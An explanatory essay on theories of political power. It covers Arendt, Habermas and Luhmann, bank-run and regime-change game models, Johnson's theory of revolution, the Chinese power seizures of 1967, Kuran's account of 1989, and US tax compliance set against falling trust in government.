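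Coleman applied his measure to the United Nations Security Council and found that its original rules had left it almost unable to act. A decision needed seven votes from the eleven members, including those of all five permanent members. If an abstention counts as a no vote, 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes could pass a resolution, or 2.8%. After the council grew to fifteen members, with nine votes needed, the figure was 2.6%. The five permanent members would have disputed that no one gained from this arrangement, since it gave each of them a veto.

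These indices treat every combination of votes as equally likely, but members of real committees often agree. If each member of the housing committee independently votes yes nine times out of ten, majority rule passes 99% of orders and a unanimity rule still passes 59%. The committee therefore loses far less power under the new rule when its members share goals, which is the situation Parsons usually had in mind.

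Under unanimity, though, agreement becomes hard to recognize. Farid soon learns not to propose orders that Edith will refuse, so they never reach a vote, as Bachrach and Baratz described. The orders that do reach a vote pass five to nil. The minutes therefore show no defeated proposals and no dissent, and a reader could easily mistake Edith's veto for consensus.

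## Arendt, Habermas and Luhmann on what power rests on

Hannah Arendt, Jürgen Habermas and Niklas Luhmann all accepted, as Parsons did, that a society's power can grow or vanish. They disagreed with him, and with one another, about why people cooperate with an authority, and so about what could bring their cooperation back. For example, a committee may pass every order five to nil because its members agree, or because four of them have learned not to propose what the fifth will refuse. The minutes look the same either way, but the committee whose members agree will probably survive a bad year better.

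### Arendt on power and violence

Arendt (1906–1975) was a political philosopher who fled Nazi Germany and settled in New York. Read counts her theory and Parsons's as the two most elaborate accounts of power as having no fixed total. In *On Violence*, Arendt (1969) attacked the assumption, which she found among theorists of both left and right, that violence is the ultimate kind of power. Mills had said this outright, and Weber had defined the state by its claim to legitimate violence. She replied that if they were right, nothing could be more powerful than a gun, and it would be hard to tell a policeman's order from a gunman's.

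Hannah Arendt defined power as people's ability to act in concert. It belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group holds together, so a person "in power" is someone whom others have empowered to act in their name. Violence depends on tools rather than numbers, so its extreme case is one person against everyone, while the extreme case of power is everyone against one person. She thought that obedience to the law is really support for it, which people never give unconditionally, so a government's hold on obedience is less reliable than that of a robber with a knife.

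This helped her explain revolutions. Governments have always had far better weapons than crowds, but they lose when soldiers and police stop carrying out orders. The weapons can then change hands, as happened within hours during the Hungarian revolution of 1956. She thought only robot soldiers could end this dependence on support, by letting one man with a button destroy whomever he pleased.

Arendt also described a smaller collapse, on the New York subway in early 1969. A train's doors failed, and the transit staff asked the passengers to get off. They refused, and the line stopped for four hours, delaying more than 50,000 people. Arendt used the case to show what happens when *authority* breaks down, by which she meant unquestioning recognition that requires neither force nor persuasion. The staff could no longer clear a train, and the passengers gained only seats on a stopped train.

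In Arendt's terms, Parsons's deflation would be a withdrawal of support. It can go unnoticed, because a regime that has lost its power may last for years if nobody tests it. In May 1968, French students who wanted to challenge the universities found they had shaken the whole government. Arendt wrote that power was lying in the street and that nobody was ready to pick it up except President de Gaulle. This image doesn't fit her own theory, because the amount of something doesn't change when one person drops it and another picks it up.

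Arendt's account of what de Gaulle did suits it better. He flew to Germany to ask General Massu and other French commanders for their support, and he offered concessions. Arendt remarked that he would not have had to leave Paris if commands had been enough. In June his government freed General Salan, who had led a revolt against him over Algeria, and his party won a large majority in a new election. Ten months later he lost a referendum and resigned. On Arendt's account, support returns when people are given a reason to act together again, and they can withdraw it just as quickly.

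Arendt and Parsons both expected a government that was losing power to rely increasingly on force. Parsons treated force as the reserve behind power, like gold behind a currency, whereas Arendt thought power and violence were opposites. She thought violence could destroy power and get instant obedience, but could not create power. She took the Soviet tanks that entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968 as a sign that Moscow's power was shrinking, though she did not deny that the tanks could win.

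Arendt did allow governments to use violence as a last resort against individuals whom the majority opposes. A city that pursues 30 landlords while 970 others make their repairs is using force to support its power, whereas a city that sends bailiffs after 2,000 landlords is using force because it has lost its power.

The two theories differ most clearly over what happens when the soldiers leave. Parsons allowed that a show of force could restore confidence, so that people would go on paying their taxes afterwards. Arendt would expect them to stop, unless something else had won their support in the meantime. That exception makes her claim hard to refute. The Allies occupied western Germany by force in 1945, and within a decade it had a government that most of its citizens supported. Arendt could say that the Germans created this power themselves when they founded a republic, but she could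 give the same explanation for any occupation that ended with a popular government.

Arendt's best example of power that is lost without anyone gaining it is terror. A ruler who relies on informers breaks up every group that might act together, including groups of his own supporters. Arendt thought that Stalin's officials relaxed the terror after his death because they saw that it would paralyze the whole country. She saw a milder form of the same loss in large bureaucracies, which she called rule by Nobody. In this "tyranny without a tyrant", citizens find no one to argue with or complain to, and everyone is equally powerless.

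Arendt thought American institutions were losing power that no one else gained. Schools, police, mail and rubbish collection were getting worse, and the country could send men to the Moon but not end the war in Vietnam. She blamed centralization, which she believed dried up local sources of power. These complaints come from one bad decade, and she did not measure the decline. But one of her examples does show the difference between Mann's two kinds of power. In 1968 Senator Eugene McCarthy drew many young rebels back into ordinary politics. In her view, the Democratic Party's managers chose to lose the presidency with their own man rather than nominate McCarthy, and so kept control of a party that could now do less.

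Arendt also disagreed with Parsons about legitimacy, which he tied to a group's goals. She thought that goals can only *justify* what a group does, because they lie in the future, whereas legitimacy comes from the past, when people came together. On her view, the mayor's flood barrier justifies the £40 charge, but the city's right to govern comes from its founding. If the barrier fails, the mayor is responsible for a bad policy, but the city may keep its legitimacy.

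Arendt noted that slaveowners, though outnumbered by their slaves, ruled through their solidarity with one another and not through better weapons. So people can act in concert to dominate others, and her definition of power does not distinguish this from concerted action that includes everyone who has to obey.

### Habermas on orders and purchases

The German philosopher and sociologist Habermas wrote an essay on Arendt's concept of power in 1977. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Habermas on Arendt's Conception of Power* (2013), he valued her attention to where power comes from, because Weber had looked only at how individuals use it to reach fixed goals. Habermas agreed with her that politicians compete for power and officials use it, but that both have to borrow it from citizens, who produce it by forming convictions together.

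Habermas objected that Arendt had left too much out of politics, including strikes, economic pressure and the struggle for office. He also thought that people can form a conviction without feeling any pressure and still be wrong, because something has kept them from raising the relevant questions. They then create real power, which others may use against them. Tenants who think that cheap flats naturally have dangerous stairs are in this position. Kenney (1991), in *Habermas y el concepto de poder en la obra de Arendt*, argues that this criticism rests on basic misunderstandings of Arendt's concept of power.

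Habermas discussed Parsons's comparison in the second volume of *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). He thought that people usually coordinate by talking until they understand each other, and that money and power let them skip much of this talk. As Giordano notes, he did not think that influence and value commitments could replace language in the same way. He also thought that power replaces language less well than money does, because the two differ in how people measure them, how they circulate and what backs them.

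Power has symbols such as uniforms, official seals and authorized signatures, but none of them puts a number on power the way a price puts a number on a thing. People use rank as a substitute, but it often misleads them, for example when a deputy really runs the office.

Power can pass from one person to another, but it is more closely tied to its holder than money is. Habermas's example was the advantage that a head of government has over a challenger at election time. Power is also harder to store than money. An election gives leaders something like a deposit for a fixed term, but they have to show their power from time to time, perhaps with a success abroad, to be sure that they still have it, whereas savers don't have to spend their money to know that it is still good.

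Habermas thought the third difference, in what backs each medium, mattered most. Both money and power are backed by legal rules and reserves. Money has the law of property and contract, and power has the law of public offices and the means of coercion. But power also needs people to accept that those who give orders have a right to give them, and Habermas saw no real counterpart to this for money. Parsons had treated legitimation as the counterpart of confidence in a currency, but Habermas argued that legitimation requires more.

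Suppose Clara sells her bicycle for £50. She and the buyer each decide whether the deal suits them, and either can walk away. They have to agree only on the price, and neither has to show that the sale is good for the city.

Her tax bill is different, because she cannot decline it, and the tax office can penalize her while she cannot penalize the office. Habermas thought that orders inherently put the recipient at this disadvantage, whereas a purchase does not inherently favour either side. Parsons's answer was that Clara gets something in return, because the tax serves goals she shares with everyone else in the city. But the people who give the orders also have the most say over which goals count as shared. If their word were final, they could name a shared goal for any demand, as the hotel owners did for the stadium, and Clara would get nothing in return for her disadvantage.

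So the balance returns only if those who must obey can examine and dispute the goals. Clara can't do this just by consulting her own interest, as she did with the bicycle, because the question is whether a goal serves the members in general. Settling that takes agreement among them. The agreement may come from a tradition, but once somebody challenges the tradition, its defenders have to give reasons. Habermas concluded that an order, unlike a purchase, depends in the end on reasons that subordinates could accept in a discussion.

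He did not mean that anyone has to debate each tax bill. Reasons are a little like a bank's reserves, in that officials seldom have to produce them but are in trouble if people ask and they have none.

One can object that the two sides of a purchase are not always equal. A man with no savings in a town with one employer cannot easily refuse the wage on offer. Habermas could answer that the man's disadvantage comes from his circumstances and would shrink if a second employer opened, while a second tax office would not make the tax optional. This seems right about the form of the two relations. But the objection still weakens the claim that only power needs justifying, since people also ask for reasons when a purchase leaves one side with no real choice.

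Habermas thought a government loses power when people stop believing that they share its goals, or when they discover that they never had a chance to dispute them. He had argued in *Legitimation Crisis* (1973) that a state can't create such belief by administrative means. His example was school curricula. While schools taught what they had always taught, few people asked why. When officials began planning the curriculum to secure agreement, they drew attention to the lack of it, because parents could now see that somebody had chosen what was taught, and they wanted reasons.

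A discussion that can change the outcome could therefore reverse the loss. The river residents, who pay the same tax as the hill residents and get less for it, might pay again if they could argue about the budget and win some of it. In *Communicative Power*, Flynn quotes Habermas's later principle that "all political power derives from the communicative power of citizens". Habermas took the concept of communicative power from Arendt and reworked it. If the principle holds, political banking has a strict limit. A mayor can announce a new obligation before anyone has agreed to it, but it adds to the city's power only if residents would accept the reasons for it.

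Arendt might have doubted that reasons do this much. She wrote that a father can lose his authority by beating his child, but also by arguing with him, because that treats the child as an equal. By this reasoning, subway staff have already lost some authority when passengers ask why they should get off. Arendt distinguished authority from power, but a city needs some of both. Answering 50,000 requests for reasons would be no easier for it than sending 50,000 bailiffs.

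### Luhmann on the alternative that both sides avoid

Luhmann (1927–1998), a German sociologist, studied with Parsons at Harvard in 1960–61. *Trust and Power* (1979) is the English edition of two of his short German books. In the earlier one he argued that people who trust a currency are trusting that others trust it too. In the later one, and in his work on media up to his death, he treated power as a way of making it likely that people will act on the decisions of strangers whose interests may be quite different from theirs, which would otherwise be unlikely.

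The entry *Power (Macht)* in *Unlocking Luhmann*, a 2021 glossary of his theory, explains how this works. One side gives an order with a threat that neither side wants carried out. The buildings department would rather not spend its money on lawyers, and the landlord would rather not have the department's contractors in his building at his expense. The landlord has more to fear, so he mends the stairs. The power consists in the difference between obeying and an alternative that both want to avoid but he wants to avoid more. Each side must also be free to act otherwise. If the landlord could not refuse, his compliance would not be a result of power, as Parsons agreed.

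Power therefore ends when the sanction begins. In the glossary's example, the United Nations told Iraq to withdraw from Kuwait, and Iraq stayed. The UN would have had power over Iraq only if Iraq had obeyed, so the war that followed in January 1991 showed that it had none. Likewise, the landlord can defeat the department without being brave, as long as he prefers the penalty to obeying.

This is too strict once we consider the people watching. When the department takes 30 landlords to court, it has failed to exercise power over them, but the other 970 may obey because of what they have seen. A threat that fails against some people can therefore become more believable to many others. Luhmann's account needs this addition and can easily include it, because people will avoid the alternative only if it looks real.

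The difference between superior and inferior gives nobody a motive to accept the lower place, and on its own it may lead to a fight. Luhmann thought that law solves this problem by adding a second distinction, between legal and illegal. Clara only has to accept that the tax bill is lawful, and she can use the same law against the tax director. She does not have to admit that the director is above her or agree that the city has chosen the right goals. Luhmann did not expect shared values to solve the problem, because people can do almost anything in the name of a value such as freedom.

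Luhmann kept a good deal from Parsons. Power is still a generalized medium with symbols and a code, force remains in the background, and the medium can inflate and deflate. But he dropped collective goals from the definition, along with the ranking of media that placed influence above power, and he added truth, love and art to the list of media. According to Kuenzler, Habermas thought that his criticism of Parsons's media excused him from a detailed study of Luhmann's. This was hasty in the case of power, because Habermas had criticized the claim that collective goals compensate the subordinate, which Luhmann did not make.

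Luhmann also changed what deflation means. For Parsons, inflation came from leaders who promised too much, and deflation from followers who withdrew their trust. For Luhmann, inflation means drawing on more trust than a medium can support, as when politicians promise decisions that they cannot take, or when an official demands what nobody can do. The department would inflate its power if it ordered 2,000 new staircases by Friday in a city with ten carpenters, because the landlords could fail even if they were willing. Deflation means leaving available trust unused, as when a government fails to take decisions that are possible and have support.

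Suppose 3% of landlords refuse repair orders, as in an ordinary year, and the department can enforce 50 orders. It could then issue about 1,660 orders and still pursue every refuser. If a timid director issues only 200, tenants miss about 1,460 repairs, of which landlords would have made roughly 1,416 without enforcement. Parsons would hardly have called this a panic, since no one has lost confidence. The department has still lost usable power that no rival has gained, and the director can restore it by issuing more orders.

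The entry on power also uses "deflation" for the case in which a power holder must either use force all the time or give up. The department was in that position in its worst year, when it enforced 50 orders and abandoned 1,950, so Luhmann's term covers Parsons's case as well. But the two kinds of deflation need different remedies. A director who issued more orders in that year would make matters worse. She would first have to make landlords want to avoid the penalty again and expect it if they refuse.

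### Whether anyone can manage confidence

A central bank can stop a run on a bank by promising to lend to it. Depositors who believe the promise have no reason to rush to withdraw their money, even if they doubt that the bankers are good people or that the bank's loans serve the public. If power rests on an alternative that people avoid, a government might also stop a loss of power without persuading people that its officials are good or that its policies serve the public.

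The department could publish a list of all 2,000 landlords and announce that it will pursue refusers strictly in that order. The first 50 then know that they will end up in court if they refuse, whatever the others do, so they will mend the stairs if being pursued costs more. The next 50 can work this out and see that they are now at the front of the queue. The same reasoning applies down the whole list, and if the landlords believe it enough, the department gets 2,000 repairs without hiring anybody. It has given no new reasons for its orders and has changed only what each landlord expects.

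The scheme is open, and it has to be. Deposit insurance is also open, and it still calms people who know that is its purpose. Other ways of managing confidence work only if people don't notice them. A city might hide that it can enforce only 50 orders, or put up posters of the mayor beside a mended staircase, but either tactic would fail once a newspaper explained it. Habermas's school planners ran into this problem, and his case against managed legitimacy is strongest against methods like these.

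His case is also strong where people object to what the orders are for. If the river residents are refusing to pay because of the budget, they may prefer the fine, and their neighbours may help them pay it. If the city worked through a list of names, each resident in turn would become a hero. Luhmann recognizes that power fails when people prefer the penalty, but he gives the city little advice about what to do next. For Habermas, the city would have to let the residents argue and be ready to spend the money differently.

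Even the landlords' list depends on cooperation that the department cannot secure by announcement. Clerks have to send the summonses, judges have to hear the cases, and contractors have to work in a hostile building. Arendt would say that the city's threat is only as good as the support of the people who carry it out. A central bank can create the money it lends in a panic. The city can pay its contractors more, but if its own officials have stopped believing in it, nobody above them can supply the missing cooperation.

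## Whether authority really collapses like a bank

The British sociologist Barry Barnes gave a general reason to think that authority can collapse like a bank. In *The Nature of Power* (1988) he argued that power rests on shared beliefs that confirm themselves. A metal disc is a coin because people believe it is a coin and accept it in shops, and their acceptance gives everyone else good evidence for the belief. The director of the city's tax office has authority in much the same way. Clerks carry out her instructions because they expect judges to uphold them, and Clara pays because she expects the clerks and judges to carry on as before. If Clara doubts the director's authority and refuses to pay, she will find that it is real.

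For Barnes, a society's power is the extra capacity for action that people have because they share knowledge of this kind, and a powerful person has discretion over how that capacity is used. He therefore agreed with Parsons that the total amount of power can vary, but he did not think it depended on shared values, since Clara only has to know what the others will do.

A belief that is true because everybody holds it would stop being true if everybody dropped it. But people seldom drop such beliefs, and we cannot tell from Barnes's argument when they will. Economists have worked out these conditions more exactly, starting with banks.

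### Two ways for the same bank to end up

The American economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of a bank run in 1983. Suppose 100 people each deposit £100 and the bank lends out all £10,000. The loans pay back double after two years, but only the original sum if the bank calls them in after one. Twenty-five depositors will need their money after a year, though nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises £120 to anyone who withdraws after a year and shares what is left among those who wait.

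If only those 25 withdraw, the bank pays them £3,000 and keeps £7,000 in loans, which become £14,000 for the other 75, or about £187 each. If all 100 come after one year, the bank can pay 83 of them in full and has £40 left for the other 17. A depositor who can wait does better by waiting if he expects up to 66 people to withdraw, and better by running if he expects more. Both outcomes are *equilibria*, meaning that nobody can do better by changing his choice if the others keep theirs.

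The buildings department has the same two possible outcomes, because each landlord also does best by doing what he or she expects the others to do. Like the department's published list, Diamond and Dybvig's remedies cost little if people believe in them. The government can insure the deposits, or the bank can announce that it will close after 25 withdrawals.

But a run on an authority differs from a run on a bank because going first is risky. At a bank, the depositors at the front of the queue get paid in full, so fear makes people hurry. The department will certainly pursue the first landlord to ignore a repair order, so each landlord would rather let others refuse first. This may be why many governments survive rumours that would make a bank fail.

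The model also gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other. Diamond and Dybvig allowed that almost anything all depositors could observe, even sunspots, might set off a run. If that were true of authority, Parsons's theory of deflation would amount to saying that confidence sometimes disappears.

### A game of refusal

In a 1998 paper on speculative attacks against currencies, the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin removed much of this arbitrariness by assuming that people know slightly different things. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) uses the same kind of game, whose applications include bank runs, currency crises and revolutions against dictators.

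Suppose a very large number of residents each decide whether to refuse a city's orders. The city's authority has a strength, θ (theta), and falls if the share of residents who refuse is at least θ. For example, an authority with a strength of 0.4 falls if at least 40% refuse. A resident who refuses loses c in any case and gains 1 if the authority falls, so he ends up with 1 − c if it falls and −c if it survives. A resident who obeys gets 0. Refusing therefore makes sense if the chance that the authority will fall is at least c.

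If everybody knew θ exactly, an authority with a strength of 0 or less would fall even if nobody refused, and one with a strength above 1 would survive even if everyone refused. Between those values there would be two equilibria, as with the bank.

Now suppose each resident has only a private impression of the authority's strength, equal to θ plus a small random error. Before forming it, he considers every strength equally likely, which economists call a *flat prior*. The rest of the derivation simplifies the one in Angeletos's 2004 lecture notes, *Morris-Shin and Global Games*.

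Residents refuse if their impression is at or below some cut-off, x\*. The weaker the authority is, the more residents have impressions below x\*, so there is a critical strength θ\* at or below which the authority falls. Two conditions determine θ\*:

1. At the critical strength, just enough people refuse. The share of residents whose impressions fall below x\* when the strength is θ\* must equal θ\*.
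2. A resident whose impression is exactly x\* must be indifferent. He must think the chance that the authority will fall is exactly c.

The errors are as likely to be too high as too low. So the chance that an impression falls below x\* when the strength is θ\* equals the chance that the strength is above θ\* when the impression is x\*. By the first condition, this chance is θ\*. The borderline resident therefore thinks that the authority will survive with probability θ\* and fall with probability 1 − θ\*. By the second condition, 1 − θ\* = c, so

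θ\* = 1 − c.

If the penalty for refusing is 0.3, the authority falls when its strength is 0.7 or less. How many people refuse also depends on the size of the errors. The table uses normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, which puts the cut-off x\* at about 0.73.

| Strength of the authority (θ) | Share that must refuse to bring it down | Share that does refuse | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
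| 0.60 | 60% | 99% | Falls |
| 0.65 | 65% | 94% | Falls |
| 0.70 | 70% | 70% | Only just falls |
| 0.75 | 75% | 32% | Survives |
| 0.80 | 80% | 7% | Survives |

An authority with a strength of 0.65 would have survived if residents had stayed calm, but 94% of them refuse. If the city raises the penalty for refusing from 0.3 to 0.4, the critical strength drops to 0.6, and only 23% refuse the same authority. Small changes in penalties or in strength can therefore produce what looks like a sudden loss of faith.

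The residents cannot just agree to be calm, because some of them will refuse whatever the others do. A resident whose impression is below about 0.03 thinks there is at least a 30% chance that the authority will fall by itself, so he will refuse. Others can work this out, which makes it worth refusing for anyone with an impression below about 0.12, then 0.19, and so on up to 0.73. The same reasoning works downwards from residents with impressions above about 1.03, who will always obey. Both lines of reasoning end at the same cut-off, so only one equilibrium remains.

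This result fails if people share news that is too accurate, because when everyone relies on the same report, each reader can predict what the others will do. Angeletos shows that the outcome remains unique as long as the standard deviation of the private errors, divided by the square of the standard deviation of the error in the public news, is no more than about 2.5. With private errors of 0.05, a newspaper report with a typical error of 0.2 gives 1.25, so there is only one outcome. A more accurate report, with a typical error of 0.1, gives 5, and some values of the report again allow two outcomes. The landlords' panic, which began with a newspaper report, may be such a case.

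### What the game leaves out

The game supports Parsons's claim that an authority can collapse faster and further than any change in its staff or laws would suggest. But the residents in the game have no view on whether the city has a right to govern them. One can include legitimacy by raising c for people who would feel guilty about refusing, or by raising θ when officials are more willing to enforce orders. Legitimacy then becomes one of several things that sustain an authority, whereas for Parsons there is no power without it. Here the game is closer to Luhmann, who explained power by the alternative that people want to avoid.

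The game also has no counterpart to power inflation. The residents face a city of given strength, and nobody can weaken it by issuing too many orders. Nothing circulates between them either, so the game does not require power to circulate as money does.

The comparison with a bank run also cannot show whether anyone gains when an authority collapses. Suppose every resident loses 5 if the authority falls, because the courts and the fire service stop working. This loss does not change anyone's choice about whether to obey, since no single resident decides the outcome and everyone suffers the loss whether or not they obeyed. The choices would also be the same if every resident gained 5 because the authority was a dictatorship. A collapse can therefore look like a bank run whether power has vanished or passed to the people who used to obey.

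In reality people can also refuse more than once. Angeletos and colleagues let them try again in later periods, when everybody knows that the authority survived the earlier attempts and must be stronger than the most pessimistic had thought. After the first attempt there is always an equilibrium in which nobody tries again, and a new wave becomes possible only if people gather new private information. Calm and dangerous periods can therefore alternate even though the authority's strength has not changed. An observer who knew that strength might be able to predict whether the authority would eventually fall, but not when.

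A government can try to stop a wave of refusal by making it less attractive to refuse, but people may draw conclusions from the attempt. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) studies an example in which a policymaker can do this before anyone attacks. If people's private information is fairly imprecise, the measure helps a strong policymaker and harms a weak one. Parsons expected that a show of force can restore confidence, and this result suggests that it should work mainly for governments that were already fairly strong.

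### Johnson's theory of revolution

In *Revolutionary Change* (1966), Chalmers Johnson, a specialist on China and Japan, based his explanation of revolutions on power deflation. He thought a society is stable when its values fit the conditions in which its people live. New technology, foreign ideas or economic change can upset this fit, and rulers then have to make reforms. If they do too little, people defer to them less, and the rulers have to rely more and more on force. Johnson called this growing reliance on force power deflation. When people come to see the force as illegitimate, the rulers have lost their authority as well.

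A government in this state can last for a while, until what Johnson called an *accelerator* brings it down. *Chalmers Johnson On Revolution*, a reader's notes on the book, lists the accelerators as military weakness, a belief among revolutionaries that they can defeat the army, and a deliberate strike when the time seems ripe. The most important is defeat in war, as in Russia and China. In terms of the game, deflation weakens the authority over years, and an accelerator is news that shows everyone how weak it has become.

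In *Theories of Revolution Reconsidered*, Aya (1979) called Johnson's argument circular. Johnson had admitted that nobody could verify the "disequilibrium" between values and conditions separately from the political crisis it was supposed to explain. He had suggested other signs of it, such as suicide rates, crime rates and the circulation of ideological newspapers, but Aya replied that these did not correlate significantly with violent struggles for the state. Aya added that countries with stable governments commonly have the same gap between values and conditions. So although anyone working backwards from a revolution will find a disequilibrium, finding one does not show whether a revolution will follow.

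Aya's criticism weakens the concept of disequilibrium more than that of power deflation, because power deflation could be measured without knowing whether a revolution followed. One could count how many police a government needs each year to collect a given amount of tax, and see whether the number rises before a revolution. Johnson did not do this, and neither did Parsons for the years of McCarthyism.

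Aya preferred to treat revolutions as contests for control of the state. Borrowing from the sociologist Charles Tilly, he wrote that a revolution is under way when a government and its rivals both demand taxes, troops and supplies, and important groups deliver them to the rivals. This is close to the view that power has a fixed total, and it suggests a good test of that view. If the taxes a government can no longer collect go to a rebel army, the rebels have gained what the government lost. If nobody collects them, the case looks more like the one Parsons described, in which power is lost and no one gains it.

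The American sociologist Theda Skocpol criticized Johnson on different grounds, arguing that revolutionary movements take over states that other pressures have already broken, rather than causing revolutions themselves. Aya endorsed this view. In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), Skocpol also argued that a government can survive for a long time without legitimacy among most of its people if its army and police hold together. At the time, South Africa's white minority was ruling a Black majority that had never consented, and it did so until 1994.

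Despite this objection, Skocpol and Johnson are closer than they might seem, because Johnson also held, according to the notes on his book, that rulers with full control of the armed forces cannot be overthrown. Both would focus on the people who work for the state, as Arendt does when she describes soldiers who stop carrying out orders. A government can probably survive losing the confidence of its subjects more easily than losing that of its own officials.

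### China, January 1967

Walder and Lu (2017), in *The Dynamics of Collapse in an Authoritarian Regime*, studied a collapse of this second kind. In the mid-1960s China had one of the most disciplined dictatorships in the world, with 2.4 million full-time party and government officials in a single hierarchy. The officials had no other employer to go to, and the party kept permanent files on their loyalty. Early in 1967, during Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution, most local governments in this hierarchy fell within about two months.

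Historians had usually attributed this to the students and workers who rebelled with Mao's encouragement. To check, Walder and Lu used histories that local governments had published, covering 2,215 cities and counties, more than 99% of those outside Tibet. Two teams of coders separately recorded the date of each "power seizure", defined as a formal declaration by rebels that they had occupied the government and party headquarters, deposed the leaders and taken over the whole city or county. The histories reported a seizure in 82% of places. They gave the exact day in 50% of places and only the month in 32%, so Walder and Lu estimated the missing days, mostly from the dates of other seizures in the same prefecture, the level of government above the county.

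Rural governments fell almost as often as urban ones, according to the annals, although few outsiders had stormed their offices. If students and workers had been the main force, the collapse should have been slower in the countryside, where less than 9% of people lived in towns.

| | Cities | Rural counties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside rebels had invaded government offices by the end of February | 58.3% | 8.2% |
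| Government was "paralyzed" by the end of January | 50.3% | 41.1% |
| Rebels had seized power by the end of February | 85.5% | 69.1% |

Walder and Lu concluded that in most counties the rebels were officials who turned on their own superiors. Their evidence about motives comes from detailed investigation reports on one province, Guangxi. In the summer of 1966, local leaders organized purges of supposedly disloyal colleagues, and many officials helped these leaders and defended them against student protesters. In October, a party conference in Beijing denounced this conduct as reactionary. An official who kept defending a superior now risked punishment as an accomplice if the superior fell. By the end of November, 520 of the 883 officials in one Guangxi county had formed rebel groups.

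On 6 January 1967 rebels took power in Shanghai. On 22 January radio stations across the country broadcast a *People's Daily* editorial urging others to do the same. By the end of the month more than half of all cities and counties had had a power seizure. Among county seizures with known dates, 47% of those before 22 January came before the seizure in the prefecture above them, compared with 18% of those after that date.

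Walder and Lu then estimated how long each place would take to have its own seizure of power, allowing for differences between provinces, how urban each place was and its ratio of officials to workers. A seizure was most likely soon after one at the next level up. The estimated wait was 35 days on the day after a higher-level seizure and 41 days a week after it. Seizures in neighbouring places of the same rank hastened the next one only before 22 January. Distance from the higher government made no difference once they allowed for the spread from higher levels to lower ones. Many officials acted because they feared that rival rebels would seize power first.

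This fits the regime change game well. An official's best choice depended on whether he expected his superior to fall, and a public announcement changed everybody's expectation on the same day. The case also gives some support to the suspicion that power is more vulnerable to a run when it all depends on a single source. Walder and Lu argue that centralization made the Chinese state strong but also made it unravel quickly, because every official was watching the same hierarchy for signals.

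The comparison with a bank is also weaker because the call for the seizures came from the top, as if the head of a bank had called for a run on it. The officials who overthrew their county leaders were responding to an editorial in Mao's name, so his ability to get people to act was still very strong. In Parsons's terms, Mao may have used his own authority to destroy the authority of those below him. Some officials may therefore have acted quickly out of obedience rather than panic, and the timing of the seizures is not enough to fully distinguish the two.

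It is also hard to say how much power vanished. Rebels took over the offices, and the army gained control when the centre sent in troops, which led to more than a year of violent conflict and ended in martial law. Both the rebels and the army gained something the old leaders had lost. But declaring a power seizure does not show whether the new leaders could collect grain or settle a dispute, and Walder and Lu did not measure this. The reports of paralysed governments and the violence that followed suggest that many of them could not. Their study shows how quickly officials can abandon a state with no obvious weakness beforehand, at least when its leader encourages them.

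### Hidden opinions in 1989

The economist Timur Kuran explained the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in "Now Out of Never" (1991). He began with *preference falsification*, his term for people pretending to support a government they dislike because opposition is dangerous. Each person has a threshold, the share of others who must be protesting before he will join in.

In Kuran's example, ten people have thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. The first person protests alone, which makes 10%, and nobody joins him. But if a bad encounter with an official lowers the second person's threshold from 20% to 10%, he joins, which makes 20%, so the third joins, which makes 30%, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. A small change in one person's threshold is enough to turn a lone protest into a revolution. Nobody could have predicted which would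 happen, because the thresholds are private.

About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, East Germany, on 9 October 1989, and the police did not shoot. Two weeks later there were several times as many marchers, and on 9 November the Berlin Wall opened. Kuran cited a survey, taken a few months afterwards, in which only 5% of East Germans said that a year earlier they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Another 18% said that they had, but not so quickly. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had also made it clear that he would not send troops to save his allies, which made protest seem less risky everywhere.

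Parsons's depositors had really put their money in the bank, but if Kuran is right, much of the East German government's apparent support never existed, and people found this out together. Lukes worried about this situation, in which obedience looks like consent because nobody can safely say otherwise. When it ended, citizens could vote, travel and take officials to court, so much of the power the government lost passed to them.

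Walder and Lu contrast their own case with Kuran's theory, which assumed that people's opinions of the government were fairly stable and that only their willingness to show them changed. Most of the Chinese officials had defended their superiors until it became dangerous. They had not been secretly hoping to overthrow them, but formed that wish over a few weeks. Both kinds of collapse are sudden, but only the kind Kuran described could have been predicted from people's private opinions.

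Walder and Lu think something closer to their own case happened in the Soviet Union. After Gorbachev introduced competitive elections in the republics, local officials who had opposed reform began to campaign for regional autonomy, and some for independence. Much of the power that the central government in Moscow lost went to the leaders of the republics, which became fifteen states.

Kuran's explanation shares a weakness with Johnson's. Anyone can choose thresholds that fit a revolution after it has happened, and if nothing happens, one can say that the thresholds were slightly different. Kuran accepted this and argued that revolutions will go on surprising people. Some independent evidence comes from an East German institute that secretly surveyed young people for years and recorded a marked fall in their attachment to the state in the later 1980s. The surveys support Kuran's claim that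 opinion of the state was worse than it looked, but they also show that opinion was changing, so the revolution did not merely reveal what people had always thought.

### Sixty years of distrust and the tax bill

Parsons also expected authority to weaken when people gradually withdraw trust. The Pew Research Center, a polling organization, has compiled answers going back to 1958 on how often Americans trust the government in Washington to do what is right. In 1964, 77% said "just about always" or "most of the time". The share has been below 30% in almost every poll since 2007, and in the mid-2020s it was about a fifth or less.

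Trust in government fell by about three quarters, but tax compliance hardly changed. If trust backed the government's power as confidence backs a currency, compliance should have fallen too. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates the *voluntary compliance rate*, the share of tax owed that people and firms pay on time without enforcement action, at about 82% to 85% for the years between 2001 and 2016. Older studies used somewhat different methods but also produced figures in the low eighties.

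One reason is that much of this compliance is not voluntary in the ordinary sense. American employers have withheld income tax from wages since 1943, and they also report those wages to the government. By the IRS's estimates, people fail to report only about 1% of wages, but about 55% of the income that nobody else reports or withholds tax on, such as a plumber's cash jobs. Clara's American counterpart would have to go to some trouble to refuse. Mann would say that the American state has a great deal of infrastructural power, which does not depend on people thinking well of Washington.

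Income that no one else reports to the IRS should be a better test, because people who distrust the government can leave it off their tax returns. The estimated share left off was 54% in 2001, 63% in the years just after the financial crisis, and 55% in 2014–16. It shows no clear upward trend, even though trust was much higher in 2001. Fear of being caught doesn't seem to have kept compliance up, since the share of individual returns the IRS audited fell by more than half between 2010 and 2019.

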